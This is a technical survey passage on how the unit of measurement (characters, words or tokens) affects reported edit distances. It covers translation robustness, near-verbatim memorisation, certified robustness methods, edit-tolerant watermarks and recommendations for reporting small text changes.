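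Another example from Fadaee and Monz shows how much the unit matters. The Transformer translated a German sentence as "I am relieved and very modest". Without the German word for *very*, the translation became "I am easier and modest". If each English word is one token, the distance is 2, from the expected deletion of "very" and the mistranslation "easier". That is within the distance limit they considered ideal. In characters, the distance is 11 and the span is also above 10, so the same thresholds would classify the change as major.

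The token count can also exaggerate harmless changes. Moving a six-token phrase within a sentence can count as 12 edits (six deletions and six insertions) even if the meaning stays the same. The annotators found that most unexpected changes were paraphrases or dropped words. The Transformer had fewer major changes than the recurrent network, but more of its major changes affected quality.

The threshold is also the same for all sentence lengths. Two translations of ten tokens or fewer are at most ten edits apart, so the difference between them never counts as major, even if they share no words.

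The instability also appears in BLEU scores, which are based on words. Fadaee and Monz translated many versions of each sentence that differed only in one number, and scored each translation. The scores for a sentence spanned 4.0 points on average for the recurrent network and 3.8 for the Transformer.

### Memorised text with small differences

Language models can memorise parts of their training data. The usual test gives a model the start of a training passage and checks whether it continues with exactly the same text. The model fails this test if a single comma differs, even though most of the passage has leaked.

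Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, therefore count near matches as well. They give the model 50 tokens and compare its next 50 with the original. In their main experiments, a continuation is a near match if its Levenshtein distance from the original is at most 5. They also define a version with Hamming distance, which compares the sequences position by position and so can count one inserted token as a mismatch at every later position. Both distances use the model's own tokens as units.

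The model samples each token from its 40 most likely choices, so one prompt can have many continuations. A passage counts as extractable if the total probability of all its near matches is at least 0.001. These probabilities cannot be added one by one because, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than a trillion sequences differ from a 50-token original in at most two positions.

Cooper and colleagues use a search that holds 20 partial continuations at each step, extends each with its 40 most likely next tokens, and keeps the 20 most probable results. At the last step, it returns up to 800 complete continuations and adds the probabilities of those within five edits. The total can be too low, because the search may miss some near matches, but it is never too high. The search takes about as much computation as drawing 20 random samples, while a reliable estimate by sampling can need about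 100,000.

For one passage of *The Great Gatsby*, a 13-billion-parameter Llama model had a 14% chance of producing the exact continuation and at least a 72% chance of producing a near match. The table gives the share of 10,000 Wikipedia sequences that the researchers could extract from OLMo 2 32B.

| Test | Exact match | Within five token edits |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely continuation only | 0.61% | 1.62% |
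| Probability over sampled continuations | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The rates stayed near zero for 5,000 sequences from Wikipedia text written after the model's training data ended, so the tolerance of five tokens does not appear to produce many matches by chance.

Larger models had more passages that only the near-match test detected. In *The Great Gatsby*, there were 76 such passages for Llama 2 7B and 1,606 for Llama 2 70B. For 1,289 of the 1,606, the 70B model had no chance of producing the exact text under this sampling method. The differences were often trivial. One near match, with a probability of 78%, had an extra space after a dash, which counts as one token edit.

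The Llama 2 models share a tokeniser, so the token unit can't explain the difference between them. Comparing models with different tokenisers is harder, because the same five-token limit allows different texts. The examples below assume that each group of three digits is one token. The counts for *doctor* come from *TokSuite*'s segmentations.

| Difference from the original | Tokeniser | Characters | Tokens | Near match? |
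|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-digit phone number replaced by one with no digit in common | Digits in threes | 10 | 4 | Yes |
| Same | One token per digit | 10 | 10 | No |
| *doctor* misspelled as *doctro* twice | GPT-2 | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| Same | Llama-3.2 | 4 | 6 | No |

One reason to study memorisation is to find leaks of private information, such as phone numbers. If the tokenizer groups digits in threes, a continuation could count as near-verbatim even though the phone number in it is entirely wrong.

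The amount of text the test covers also depends on the tokeniser. Fifty tokens cover about 200 characters if tokens average four characters each, but only 50 if each token is a single character. For an exact match to have a probability of 0.001, the model must give each correct token a probability of about 87% on average, which is about 97% per character with the longer tokens and 87% with the shorter ones. A model with shorter tokens therefore fails the same privacy test by reproducing less text, at a lower probability per character.

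Setting the prefix, the continuation and the tolerance in characters would remove these differences. The basic search would still work, since it measures distance only after finding continuations. A faster version, which discards continuations as soon as they can no longer finish within the limit, needs a distance counted in tokens.

### Certificates from random deletion

A robustness certificate guarantees that a classifier gives the same answer for every input within a certain edit distance, called the radius, of the original. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) obtains one by making many copies of the input, deleting each element of each copy with a fixed probability, and running an ordinary classifier on what is left. Each class's score is the share of copies that the classifier assigns to it.

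The guarantee comes from the chance that the random deletions remove every changed element. Suppose an attacker substitutes r elements, and the system deletes the same positions from the original and the altered input. If the system deletes each element with probability p, it removes all r changed elements with probability p^r, and the classifier then gives the two identical copies the same label. The labels can differ only in the remaining cases, so the score of the winning class can fall by at most 1 − p^r.

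Huang and colleagues prove that the same limit holds for any mixture of r insertions, deletions and substitutions. If the winning class has score μ and needs a score of at least ν to keep winning, the certified radius is

r = ⌊log(1 + ν − μ) / log p⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number.

With a score of 0.95, a threshold of 0.5 and a deletion probability of 0.9, the formula gives 5.67, so the radius is 5 edits. The table shows how far the score could fall.

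| Edits | Chance that all are deleted | Lowest possible score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.850 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.679 |
| 5 | 0.590 | 0.540 |
| 6 | 0.531 | 0.481 |

In practice, the system estimates the score from a sample of copies, so the guarantee holds with a chosen high probability, not with certainty.

The proof works for elements of any kind. In the tests of RS-Del, the elements were the bytes of Windows programs, which a malware classifier read directly without a tokeniser, so one changed byte was always one edit. With 99.5% of bytes deleted, the median radius on one dataset was 137 bytes, and accuracy was 96.5%, compared with 98.9% for an ordinary classifier.

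Even a perfect score of 1 would give a radius of only 138 at that deletion rate. With 90% deleted, the maximum radius is 6, which was also the measured median. The deletion rate therefore determined most of the radius, and the classifier's score was usually high enough to bring the radius close to its maximum.

*CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to text with any number of classes. Edits could raise another class's score by as much as they lower the top class's score, so the certificate uses the gap between the two. If two classes score 0.95 and 0.05 and the deletion probability is 0.9, the radius is again 5.

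*CERT-ED* calls its units tokens, but in its experiments they are words separated by spaces. The classifier, RoBERTa, applies its own subword tokeniser only after random deletion has removed whole words. A misspelled word therefore counts as one edit, however many subword tokens RoBERTa splits it into. Across five datasets, the median radius ranged from 2 to 8 words. On film reviews, the median was 2 words and accuracy was 88.3%, compared with 93.5% without the certificate.

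A radius in words is easy to convert into characters. A character edit that leaves the spaces alone changes at most one word. Adding or removing a space can split a word or join two, which counts as at most two word edits. A radius of 8 words therefore covers any four character edits, or any eight that don't affect spaces. It also covers larger changes, because changing every letter of a word is still one word edit.

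### Converting a token radius into characters

The definition in *CERT-ED* would also allow subword tokens as the unit, though neither study tested this. If the radius of 5 in the worked example were measured in subword tokens and each typo counted as three edits, the certificate would cover one typo but not two, which would count as six.

Tao and colleagues measured an average of about three token edits per changed character, but converting a guaranteed radius from tokens to characters requires the largest number of token edits that any single character edit can cause. If that number is A, a radius of R tokens covers ⌊R/A⌋ character edits. With R = 5, the guaranteed character radius falls to zero if even one possible typo causes six token edits.

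The proved limits that hold for every text are too large to help here, because for GPT-2 they run to millions of token edits. For one short text, a program can find A for the first edit by trying every one-character edit. A text of 200 characters with an alphabet of 100 symbols has about 40,000 of these, and the program would only have to tokenise each result, not run the classifier on it. Certifying two one-character edits is harder because the second applies to a text that the first has already changed, so the program must also check how many token edits a one-character edit can cause in those altered texts.

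A higher deletion probability gives a larger radius but leaves less input for the classifier. The table uses a fixed score of 0.95, a fixed threshold of 0.5, and an assumed maximum of three token edits per typo.

| Deletion probability | Radius in tokens | Typos covered | Tokens left out of 200, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 2 | 0 | 40 |
| 0.90 | 5 | 1 | 20 |
| 0.95 | 11 | 3 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 59 | 19 | 2 |

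The last row is unrealistic for most tasks, since a classifier given two tokens of a review will rarely reach a score of 0.95. Amplification therefore makes typos harder to cover. To cover three typos instead of one, the classifier would have to do equally well with half as many tokens.

A token radius that covers few typos can still cover large changes of meaning. Five token edits can replace five common words or insert *not*. In *RS-Del*, Huang and colleagues give the example "He likes cat", which is one word away from both "He loves cat" and "He hates cat". A sentiment classifier with a certified radius of one word must give all three sentences the same label, so it is wrong about at least one.

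In characters, *likes* is two edits from *loves* and three from *hates*, so a radius of 2 around *likes* would include *loves* and exclude *hates*. Character distance doesn't always separate meanings this well, since changing one letter turns *now* into *not*. But a certificate that covers one typo, measured in characters, doesn't automatically cover replacing any word with any other.

### A certificate in characters

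*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) presents LipsLev, a method for certifying robustness to character edits directly. LipsLev limits how much one edit can change the gap between the scores of two classes. If the winning class leads by 2.3 and each edit can reduce the lead by at most 1, two edits can't change the answer, so the certified radius is 2.

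The limit per edit is called a Lipschitz constant. LipsLev calculates one for each layer of the network and multiplies them. During training, it scales each layer so that its constant is at most 1, to keep the product from growing too large. Unlike the guarantee from random deletion, this one holds with certainty, and it needs only one run of the classifier.

The table shows the share of texts that the classifier labelled correctly and could certify. For each dataset, it uses the model version with the best certified result at one edit.

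| Dataset | Accuracy without edits | Certified for 1 character edit | Certified for 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake-News | 98.0% | 91.3% | 75.3% |
| AG-News (news topics) | 74.8% | 38.8% | 13.9% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 74.6% | 31.4% | 5.9% |
| SST-2 (short review extracts) | 69.7% | 18.7% | 1.8% |

The Fake-News results come from only 50 articles. Longer texts were generally easier to certify, probably because one letter matters less in them.

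Some texts fail certification because of the proof method rather than the classifier. On AG-News, the researchers also tried every one-character edit, up to 85,686 versions of a single text. The classifier was correct on all versions of 62.1% of the texts, but LipsLev could certify only 38.8%. Trying every version took about 29 seconds per text, compared with a hundredth of a second for LipsLev, and was impractical for two edits.

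*CERT-ED* reports a median radius of 2 words on AG-News, with an accuracy of 93.3%. This looks much stronger than LipsLev's result, and two word edits also include any two typos that leave the spaces alone. But the difference is weak evidence about which unit is easier to certify, because *CERT-ED* smooths a large pretrained Transformer and gives a probabilistic guarantee, while LipsLev covers a small character-level network with one convolutional layer.

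Abad Rocamora and colleagues list tokenisers among the obstacles to certifying Transformers this way, because the method would need a Lipschitz constant for the tokeniser. That constant is the tokeniser's largest possible amplification, and in ordinary English the length of pre-tokens could limit it. Standard attention would still be an obstacle because it has no finite Lipschitz constant.

### Watermarks that tolerate token edits

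A text watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that shows which model wrote a text. The provider uses a secret key to influence the model's choice of tokens, and a detector with the same key looks for the pattern. Since people often edit generated text, researchers try to prove how many edits a watermark can survive.

Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models*, use a long sequence of random numbers as the key. Their detector aligns the text with this sequence, allowing for insertions and deletions much as Levenshtein distance does. In tests on two models, it reliably detected the watermark in 35 tokens after random edits to 40% to 50% of the tokens. With a third model, which answered users' instructions, it detected the watermark in only about a quarter of the responses even without edits, because their wording is more predictable.

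The proved guarantee is weaker than those experimental results. It also measures edits in tokens, with a substitution counted as two edits. When edits include insertions and deletions, the guarantee becomes uninformative once more than a fairly small fraction of the tokens are edited, and that fraction shrinks as the detector compares longer blocks of text.

Golowich and Moitra (2025) prove a stronger result in *Edit Distance Robust Watermarks via Indexing Pseudorandom Codes*. Their watermark survives insertions, deletions and substitutions in a constant fraction of the tokens, even if an adversary chooses the edits. That fraction doesn't shrink as the text gets longer. No efficient program without the key can tell the watermarked output from the model's normal output.

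The scheme handles insertions and deletions by making each token point to a position in a hidden code. A surviving token still points to the same position even if edits have moved it within the text. The proof requires a large vocabulary and output with enough entropy, meaning that there are often several plausible next tokens. It doesn't give a percentage for any particular language model.

Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026), in *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?*, relax the entropy condition but cover fewer kinds of edit. They require only one bit of entropy, equivalent to a choice between two equally likely tokens, in a constant fraction of the tokens. Their basic guarantee covers random substitutions in just under half of the tokens, but not edits chosen by an adversary. They argue that counting edits in tokens is more realistic than counting them in a binary encoding of the tokens,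 because token edits correspond to changes such as replacing words with synonyms.

This argument works well for synonyms but less well for spelling. Suppose each word is normally one token, and a guarantee covers token edits equal to 10% of the text's length. In a 100-word text, it would cover ten words replaced by one-token synonyms, but only three misspelled words if each misspelling takes three token edits. A guarantee limited to substitutions may not cover misspellings, since they often change the number of tokens.

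If a model writes a word in non-canonical tokens, the token sequence can change even when nobody edits the text, because the detector receives only the text and has to tokenize it again. Golowich and Moitra count these differences among the edits their watermark tolerates. They say the edit distance would likely be small, but they don't prove it.

### A watermark scored in bytes

*Tokenization-Invariant Watermarking* (Li, 2026) detects its watermark without a tokeniser. The detector deletes spaces and invisible formatting characters, then reads the remaining text as UTF-8 bytes. At each position, the key and the preceding bytes determine which of the 256 possible byte values are "green". The model still generates tokens, but the watermark makes it favour those whose bytes are mostly green. The detector counts the green bytes and checks whether there are more than expected by chance.

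Adding a space does not change the score, because the detector deletes it. For other edits, the effect depends on the number of bytes changed and on L, the number of preceding bytes that determine each green set. A one-byte edit affects at most 1 + L scored positions, which is two in Li's main design. The effect is the same whether a tokeniser would split the altered word into two tokens or six.

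This allows a guarantee in bytes. Suppose a text has 1,000 scored bytes, half of which would be green by chance, and the detector requires at least 564 green bytes. If the text has 600, and each one-byte substitution can remove at most two green bytes, the detector will still flag the text after any 18 substitutions.

Replacing one three-byte Chinese character with another can affect up to four scored positions, so the guarantee depends on the writing system, although it does not depend on the tokeniser.

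Li also compared different units under the same rules. The table gives the AUC, the probability that a watermarked text scores higher than an unwatermarked one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The edited texts had adversarial changes to 5% of their words.

| Unit | Qwen3-8B, unedited | Qwen3-8B, edited | Gemma 4 E4B, unedited | Gemma 4 E4B, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.89 | 0.33 |
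| Word | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.89 | 0.31 |
| Character | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Byte | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.83 | 0.61 |

Characters and bytes retained more of the signal than tokens and words, but their signal was weaker to begin with. Characters did at least as well as bytes, so the benefit probably comes from using a small unit, not from bytes in particular.

The guarantee is only useful if the watermark is strong enough to detect. When Li limited outputs to 200 tokens, the median number of guaranteed byte substitutions was zero. With a limit of 400 tokens, it was 6 for Qwen3-8B and 12 for Gemma 4 E4B. Those figures use a fixed detection threshold that Li had not calibrated on human writing. With thresholds set to flag only 1% of human texts, two earlier versions of the detector found none of 128 watermarked outputs.

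## How should a small change be measured and reported?

A report on a small change should give at least two distances, one in characters and one in tokens, because either can be large when the other is small or zero. Neither distance shows whether the meaning has changed, so a test that depends on meaning needs a separate check of meaning.

### Choose the unit from the question

Typing and scanning errors affect characters, so characters are the natural unit for measuring them. Words suit tests of rewording, and tokens suit questions about what the model receives, such as whether a new tokeniser reproduces the output of an old one. To test whether a model wrongly changes its answer, the experimenter must first know that the right answer is still the same, which an edit count cannot establish.

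A paper should report both character distance and token distance, because token distances from different tokenisers can't be compared and character distance doesn't show how the model's input changed. It should also give the raw number of edits and the length of both texts in each unit, so that readers can calculate any normalised distance.

### Prepare both texts in the same way

Programs that delete words often split the text at spaces and rejoin the remaining words with single spaces. This removes double spaces and line breaks, so the text can change even if the program deletes no words. Tao and colleagues warn that comparing such text with the raw sentence inflates the apparent differences between models. They normalised the spaces in the clean text too, so a noise rate of zero produced no change. Running any noise program at a rate of zero is a quick way to find this kind of error.

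Unicode can cause a similar problem because it has two ways to write *é*, as a single character or as an *e* followed by a separate accent. The two forms look the same to readers, but changing the first into the second takes two character edits. According to *TokSuite*, the tokenisers of GPT-2 and Llama-3.2 leave both forms as they are, while Qwen-3's converts both to the single character. Accidentally mixing the two forms would therefore add token edits for GPT-2 but not for Qwen-3.

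Converting both texts to the same form first prevents this, but the conversion shouldn't remove the change under study. If that change is the use of styled letters, for example, NFKC would turn them back into ordinary ones and leave nothing to test.

### Name the exact tokeniser and the formula

A model's name doesn't always identify its tokeniser. The Gemma-2 paper describes a unigram tokeniser, but *TokSuite* notes that the Hugging Face implementation specifies byte-pair encoding. Qwen-3's tokeniser divides text by the same rules as GPT-4's, except that it splits numbers into single digits instead of groups of three. A report should therefore give the tokeniser's source and version.

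A report of normalised edit distance should also say whether the length includes the start marker that many tokenisers add. For a five-token sentence, including the marker changes the normalised distance for two edits from 0.40 to 0.33. Dividing by the length of the longer text instead of the clean text can make a similar difference.

*Reasoning on the Manifold* (Ruan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a character similarity of about 0.83 between *calculate* and *calculation*. The words are three edits apart, so dividing by the 11 letters of the longer word and subtracting the result from 1 gives 0.73. If a substitution counts as two edits, the distance is four, and dividing by the combined length of 20 letters before subtracting from 1 gives 0.80. Neither result matches the reported figure, so a reader would need to know the paper's formula to reproduce it.

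### Match the number of edits as well as the noise rate

The same noise rate can damage very different numbers of words depending on whether it is applied per character or per word. To avoid this, an experimenter can misspell one word in one copy of a sentence and replace one word in another copy, then repeat the test with two and three words. The noise rate is still worth reporting because it allows comparison with earlier studies.

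The unit to which an error rate applies can change even within one study. Niu and colleagues misspelled each word with a probability of 10% in English, German, French and Finnish. In Japanese, which has no spaces between words, they applied the 10% to each character, so a two-character word had a 19% chance of containing an error.

A stricter design changes the token distance but keeps the word and the number of character edits the same. In the toy tokeniser, leaving the *w* out of *newest* gives a token distance of 2, while leaving out the second *e* gives 4. If models did consistently worse on the typo with the larger token distance over many pairs, that would be good evidence that token distance itself matters. The two typos in each pair would need to be about equally easy for people to read, since some missing letters make a word harder to recognise.

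A test that uses random noise also needs enough texts. Tao and colleagues estimate that redrawing the noise shifts an embedding model's overall score by about 7% when the test has 50 sentence pairs, and by 2.3% when it has 1,379. Their embedding models differed by only about 2% under word deletion, so a test with 50 pairs could easily have missed those differences or produced false ones.

### Add a retokenised copy of the clean text

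A retokenised copy shows how much of a typo's effect could come from the new segmentation alone. As a control, it should split the same word that the typo damages and be the same token distance from the original text. If accuracy falls only with the typo, the cause is either the wrong letters or the particular tokens they produce.

The experimenter has to give the model the token sequence directly, because converting the copy to text and tokenising it again would restore the canonical segmentation and remove the control. The experimenter should also decode the sequence once to confirm that the text is unchanged.

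The same check is useful for a model's output. The phantom edits that Ayoobi and colleagues describe would count as changes in a comparison of token IDs, but most would disappear in a comparison of the decoded text.

This control isn't possible for every model. A tokeniser that uses only single bytes, such as ByT5's, can segment a text in only one way.

### Check whether the meaning has changed

Michel, Li and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* that an attack on a translation system reveals a fault only if it keeps the meaning of the input and destroys the meaning of the output. To measure this, they asked people to rate how similar two sentences are in meaning, from 0 to 5. A score of 2 means some key information differs. A 4 means the meaning is essentially the same but some expressions are unnatural, and a 5 means the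 meaning is essentially the same and both sentences are well formed. Two people rated each pair, and a third settled disagreements.

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so the researchers also tested three automatic scores against them. On 900 pairs of French sentences, the correlation with the human ratings was 0.59 for chrF, 0.44 for METEOR and 0.42 for BLEU. METEOR, unlike BLEU, counts synonyms and different forms of a word as matches.

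ChrF measures how much two texts overlap in short runs of characters, called character n-grams. For each length from one to six characters, ignoring spaces, it calculates the share of each text's runs that also appear in the other. It averages these shares over the six lengths and combines them into a score from 0 to 100, giving more weight to the share of the original's runs that were kept. Because chrF needs no tokeniser, a given pair of texts gets the same score for every model.

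The main weakness of chrF is its handling of misspellings in short sentences. Michel and colleagues changed "C'était en Juillet 1969." to "C'étiat en Jiullet 1969.", which most French readers would still understand. The change preserves all the individual characters and 14 of the 20 pairs of neighbouring characters, but only 4 of the 16 six-character runs, and the chrF score is 54. A longer sentence with three misspelled words scored 81. Among sentences with swapped letters, the correlation between chrF and the human ratings was only 0.38.

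Of the French pairs that people rated 4 or 5, 90% had a chrF above 78. That percentage doesn't show how many of the pairs above 78 had changed in meaning, so it doesn't establish 78 as a safe threshold for accepting changes.

Measuring the input as well as the output can change which attack looks strongest. The table shows three attacks on a French-to-English system, each replacing three words. All scores use chrF, divided by 100.

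| Allowed replacements | Similarity of input | Relative fall in output score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any word | 0.74 | 0.26 | 1.00 |
| Words with similar vectors | 0.78 | 0.15 | 0.93 |
| Same word with letters swapped | 0.87 | 0.24 | 1.10 |

Michel and colleagues call an attack successful if the sum exceeds 1, meaning that the output lost a larger share of its score than the input did. Replacing words freely damaged the translation most, but it also changed the input most. Swapping letters did nearly as much damage while changing the input less. But the choice of score favours swapped letters, because they leave most characters in place. When the researchers used METEOR for German and Czech, replacements with similar vectors preserved the input better.

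Ruan and colleagues use character similarity alongside token accuracy. They study diffusion language models, which write by filling in hidden tokens instead of working from left to right. To check a model's solution to a problem, they hide 90% of its tokens, have the model restore them, and compare the two versions. Token accuracy is the share of hidden tokens that the model restores exactly. Character similarity gives credit for near matches such as *occured* and *occurred*, which may have no tokens in common.

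Each score fails on some of their examples:

- Changing "18 dollars" to "81 dollars" in a short sentence leaves a character similarity of about 0.93, although the answer is now wrong.
- A score based on sentence embeddings has the same problem, at about 0.85.
- Token accuracy stays at about 0.9 when *sells* becomes *buys*, but it falls to about 0.3 for a harmless paraphrase.

Ruan and colleagues tested how well different scores separated correct solutions to school mathematics problems from wrong ones. Token accuracy had an AUC of 0.640 and character similarity 0.638, where 0.5 is chance. Checking whether the numbers were preserved reached 0.796, and checking the final answer reached 0.819. The test measured correctness rather than meaning, but it suggests checking the important facts directly, which in a mathematics test means confirming that a typo has not changed a number.

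### Measure the response within one tokeniser first

Niu and colleagues use a robustness ratio and a second measure called consistency. The robustness ratio is the score on noisy text divided by the score on clean text. Consistency is the similarity between the translations of the noisy and clean texts. They calculate it by scoring each translation against the other with BLEU and taking the harmonic mean of the two scores, a kind of average that stays close to the lower value.

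In the English-to-German test, misspellings reduced the standard system's BLEU score from 39.7 to 29.4, so its robustness, the ratio of the two scores, was 74%. Its consistency was 61%. The relative drop in *TokSuite* is 1 minus the same kind of ratio, calculated from accuracy instead of BLEU. A report should give both scores with any such ratio, because a poor system can have a high ratio.

Consistency is useful when there is no human translation to compare with. If the two outputs are identical, their quality must be the same. But two different translations can be equally good, so consistency can fall without any loss of quality. Niu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.91 to 0.98 between the two measures within each language pair. That analysis combined several noise levels, and heavier noise lowers both measures, so part of the correlation is expected. At a fixed noise level, the measures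 still ranked the systems in the same order in nearly every case.

Both measures assume that the right translation stays the same. A system that translated *yes* and *no* identically would be perfectly consistent, and wrong.

Neither measure includes the size of the input change. Sperduti and Moreo describe one that does, the target-source noise ratio, which Anastasopoulos proposed in 2019. It divides the distance between the two outputs by the distance between the two inputs. The result depends on the unit of the input distance, so the problem of choosing between characters and tokens remains.

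The fairest first comparison is between models that share a tokeniser, such as a base model and its instruction-tuned version, because every edit has the same token distance for both. Comparisons across tokenisers can follow, reporting one character distance for each edit and a separate token distance for each model.

Going straight to the second kind of comparison leaves the cause unclear. Zhu and colleagues measured how far typos diverted the attention of four models. Typos diverted attention most in Qwen3.5-9B, followed by Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and the order was the same for two kinds of typo at three noise levels. Vocabulary size doesn't explain the order, since Llama's vocabulary is much larger than Mistral's, but other features of the tokenisers, the architecture or the training might.

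### One sentence from start to finish

Suppose a test uses the sentence "The doctor said yes." and GPT-2's tokeniser, which encodes each word and the full stop as one token. The test has three altered versions:

| Version | Text | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | The doctor said yes. | `The doctor said yes .` |
| Typo | The doctro said yes. | `The doct ro said yes .` |
| Word swap | The doctor said no. | `The doctor said no .` |
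| Retokenised copy | The doctor said yes. | `The doct or said yes .` |

The retokenised copy is a close control because it has the same token distance as the typo and shares the token `doct` with it. The next table gives the number of edits, with the normalised distance in brackets. The clean sentence has 20 characters, four words and five tokens. Llama-3.2's tokeniser splits the typo into `do ct ro`, so its retokenised copy uses `do ct or`.

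| Version | Characters | Words | Tokens, GPT-2 | Tokens, Llama-3.2 | chrF | Same meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typo | 2 (0.10) | 1 (0.25) | 2 (0.40) | 3 (0.60) | 69 | Yes |
| Word swap | 3 (0.15) | 1 (0.25) | 1 (0.20) | 1 (0.20) | 74 | No |
| Retokenised copy | 0 | 0 | 2 (0.40) | 3 (0.60) | 100 | Yes |

Suppose we give a model each version and ask whether the doctor agreed. It answers yes for the typo, no for the word swap and yes for the retokenised copy. All three answers are correct. But someone who saw only the GPT-2 token column would find that the answer changed after the smallest edit and stayed the same after two edits that were each twice as large, and might conclude that the model is too sensitive to small changes.

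The character column does rank the word swap as a larger change than the typo, but only because *yes* and *no* have no letters in common. ChrF, like the token column, wrongly scores the word swap as closer to the original than the typo. This is because the typo is in the middle of the sentence, where it disrupts more of the overlapping character sequences, while *yes* is near the end. A person using the scale of Michel and colleagues would probably give the typo a 4 and the word swap a 2 or less.

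The noise ratio depends heavily on the unit used to measure the input. If the typo changed one word in a four-word translation, the output distance would be 0.25. Dividing by the input distance gives a ratio of 2.5 in characters, 1 in words and about 0.6 in GPT-2 tokens. The same translation error would therefore look magnified in characters and reduced in tokens. For the retokenised copy, the ratio in characters is undefined because the input distance is zero.

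A full description of the typo might read: "Two adjacent letters are swapped in one of four words. This makes 2 character edits out of 20, and 2 token edits out of 5 with GPT-2's tokeniser, not counting a start marker. The meaning is unchanged." The report would then give the model's results on the clean sentence, the typo and the retokenised copy.
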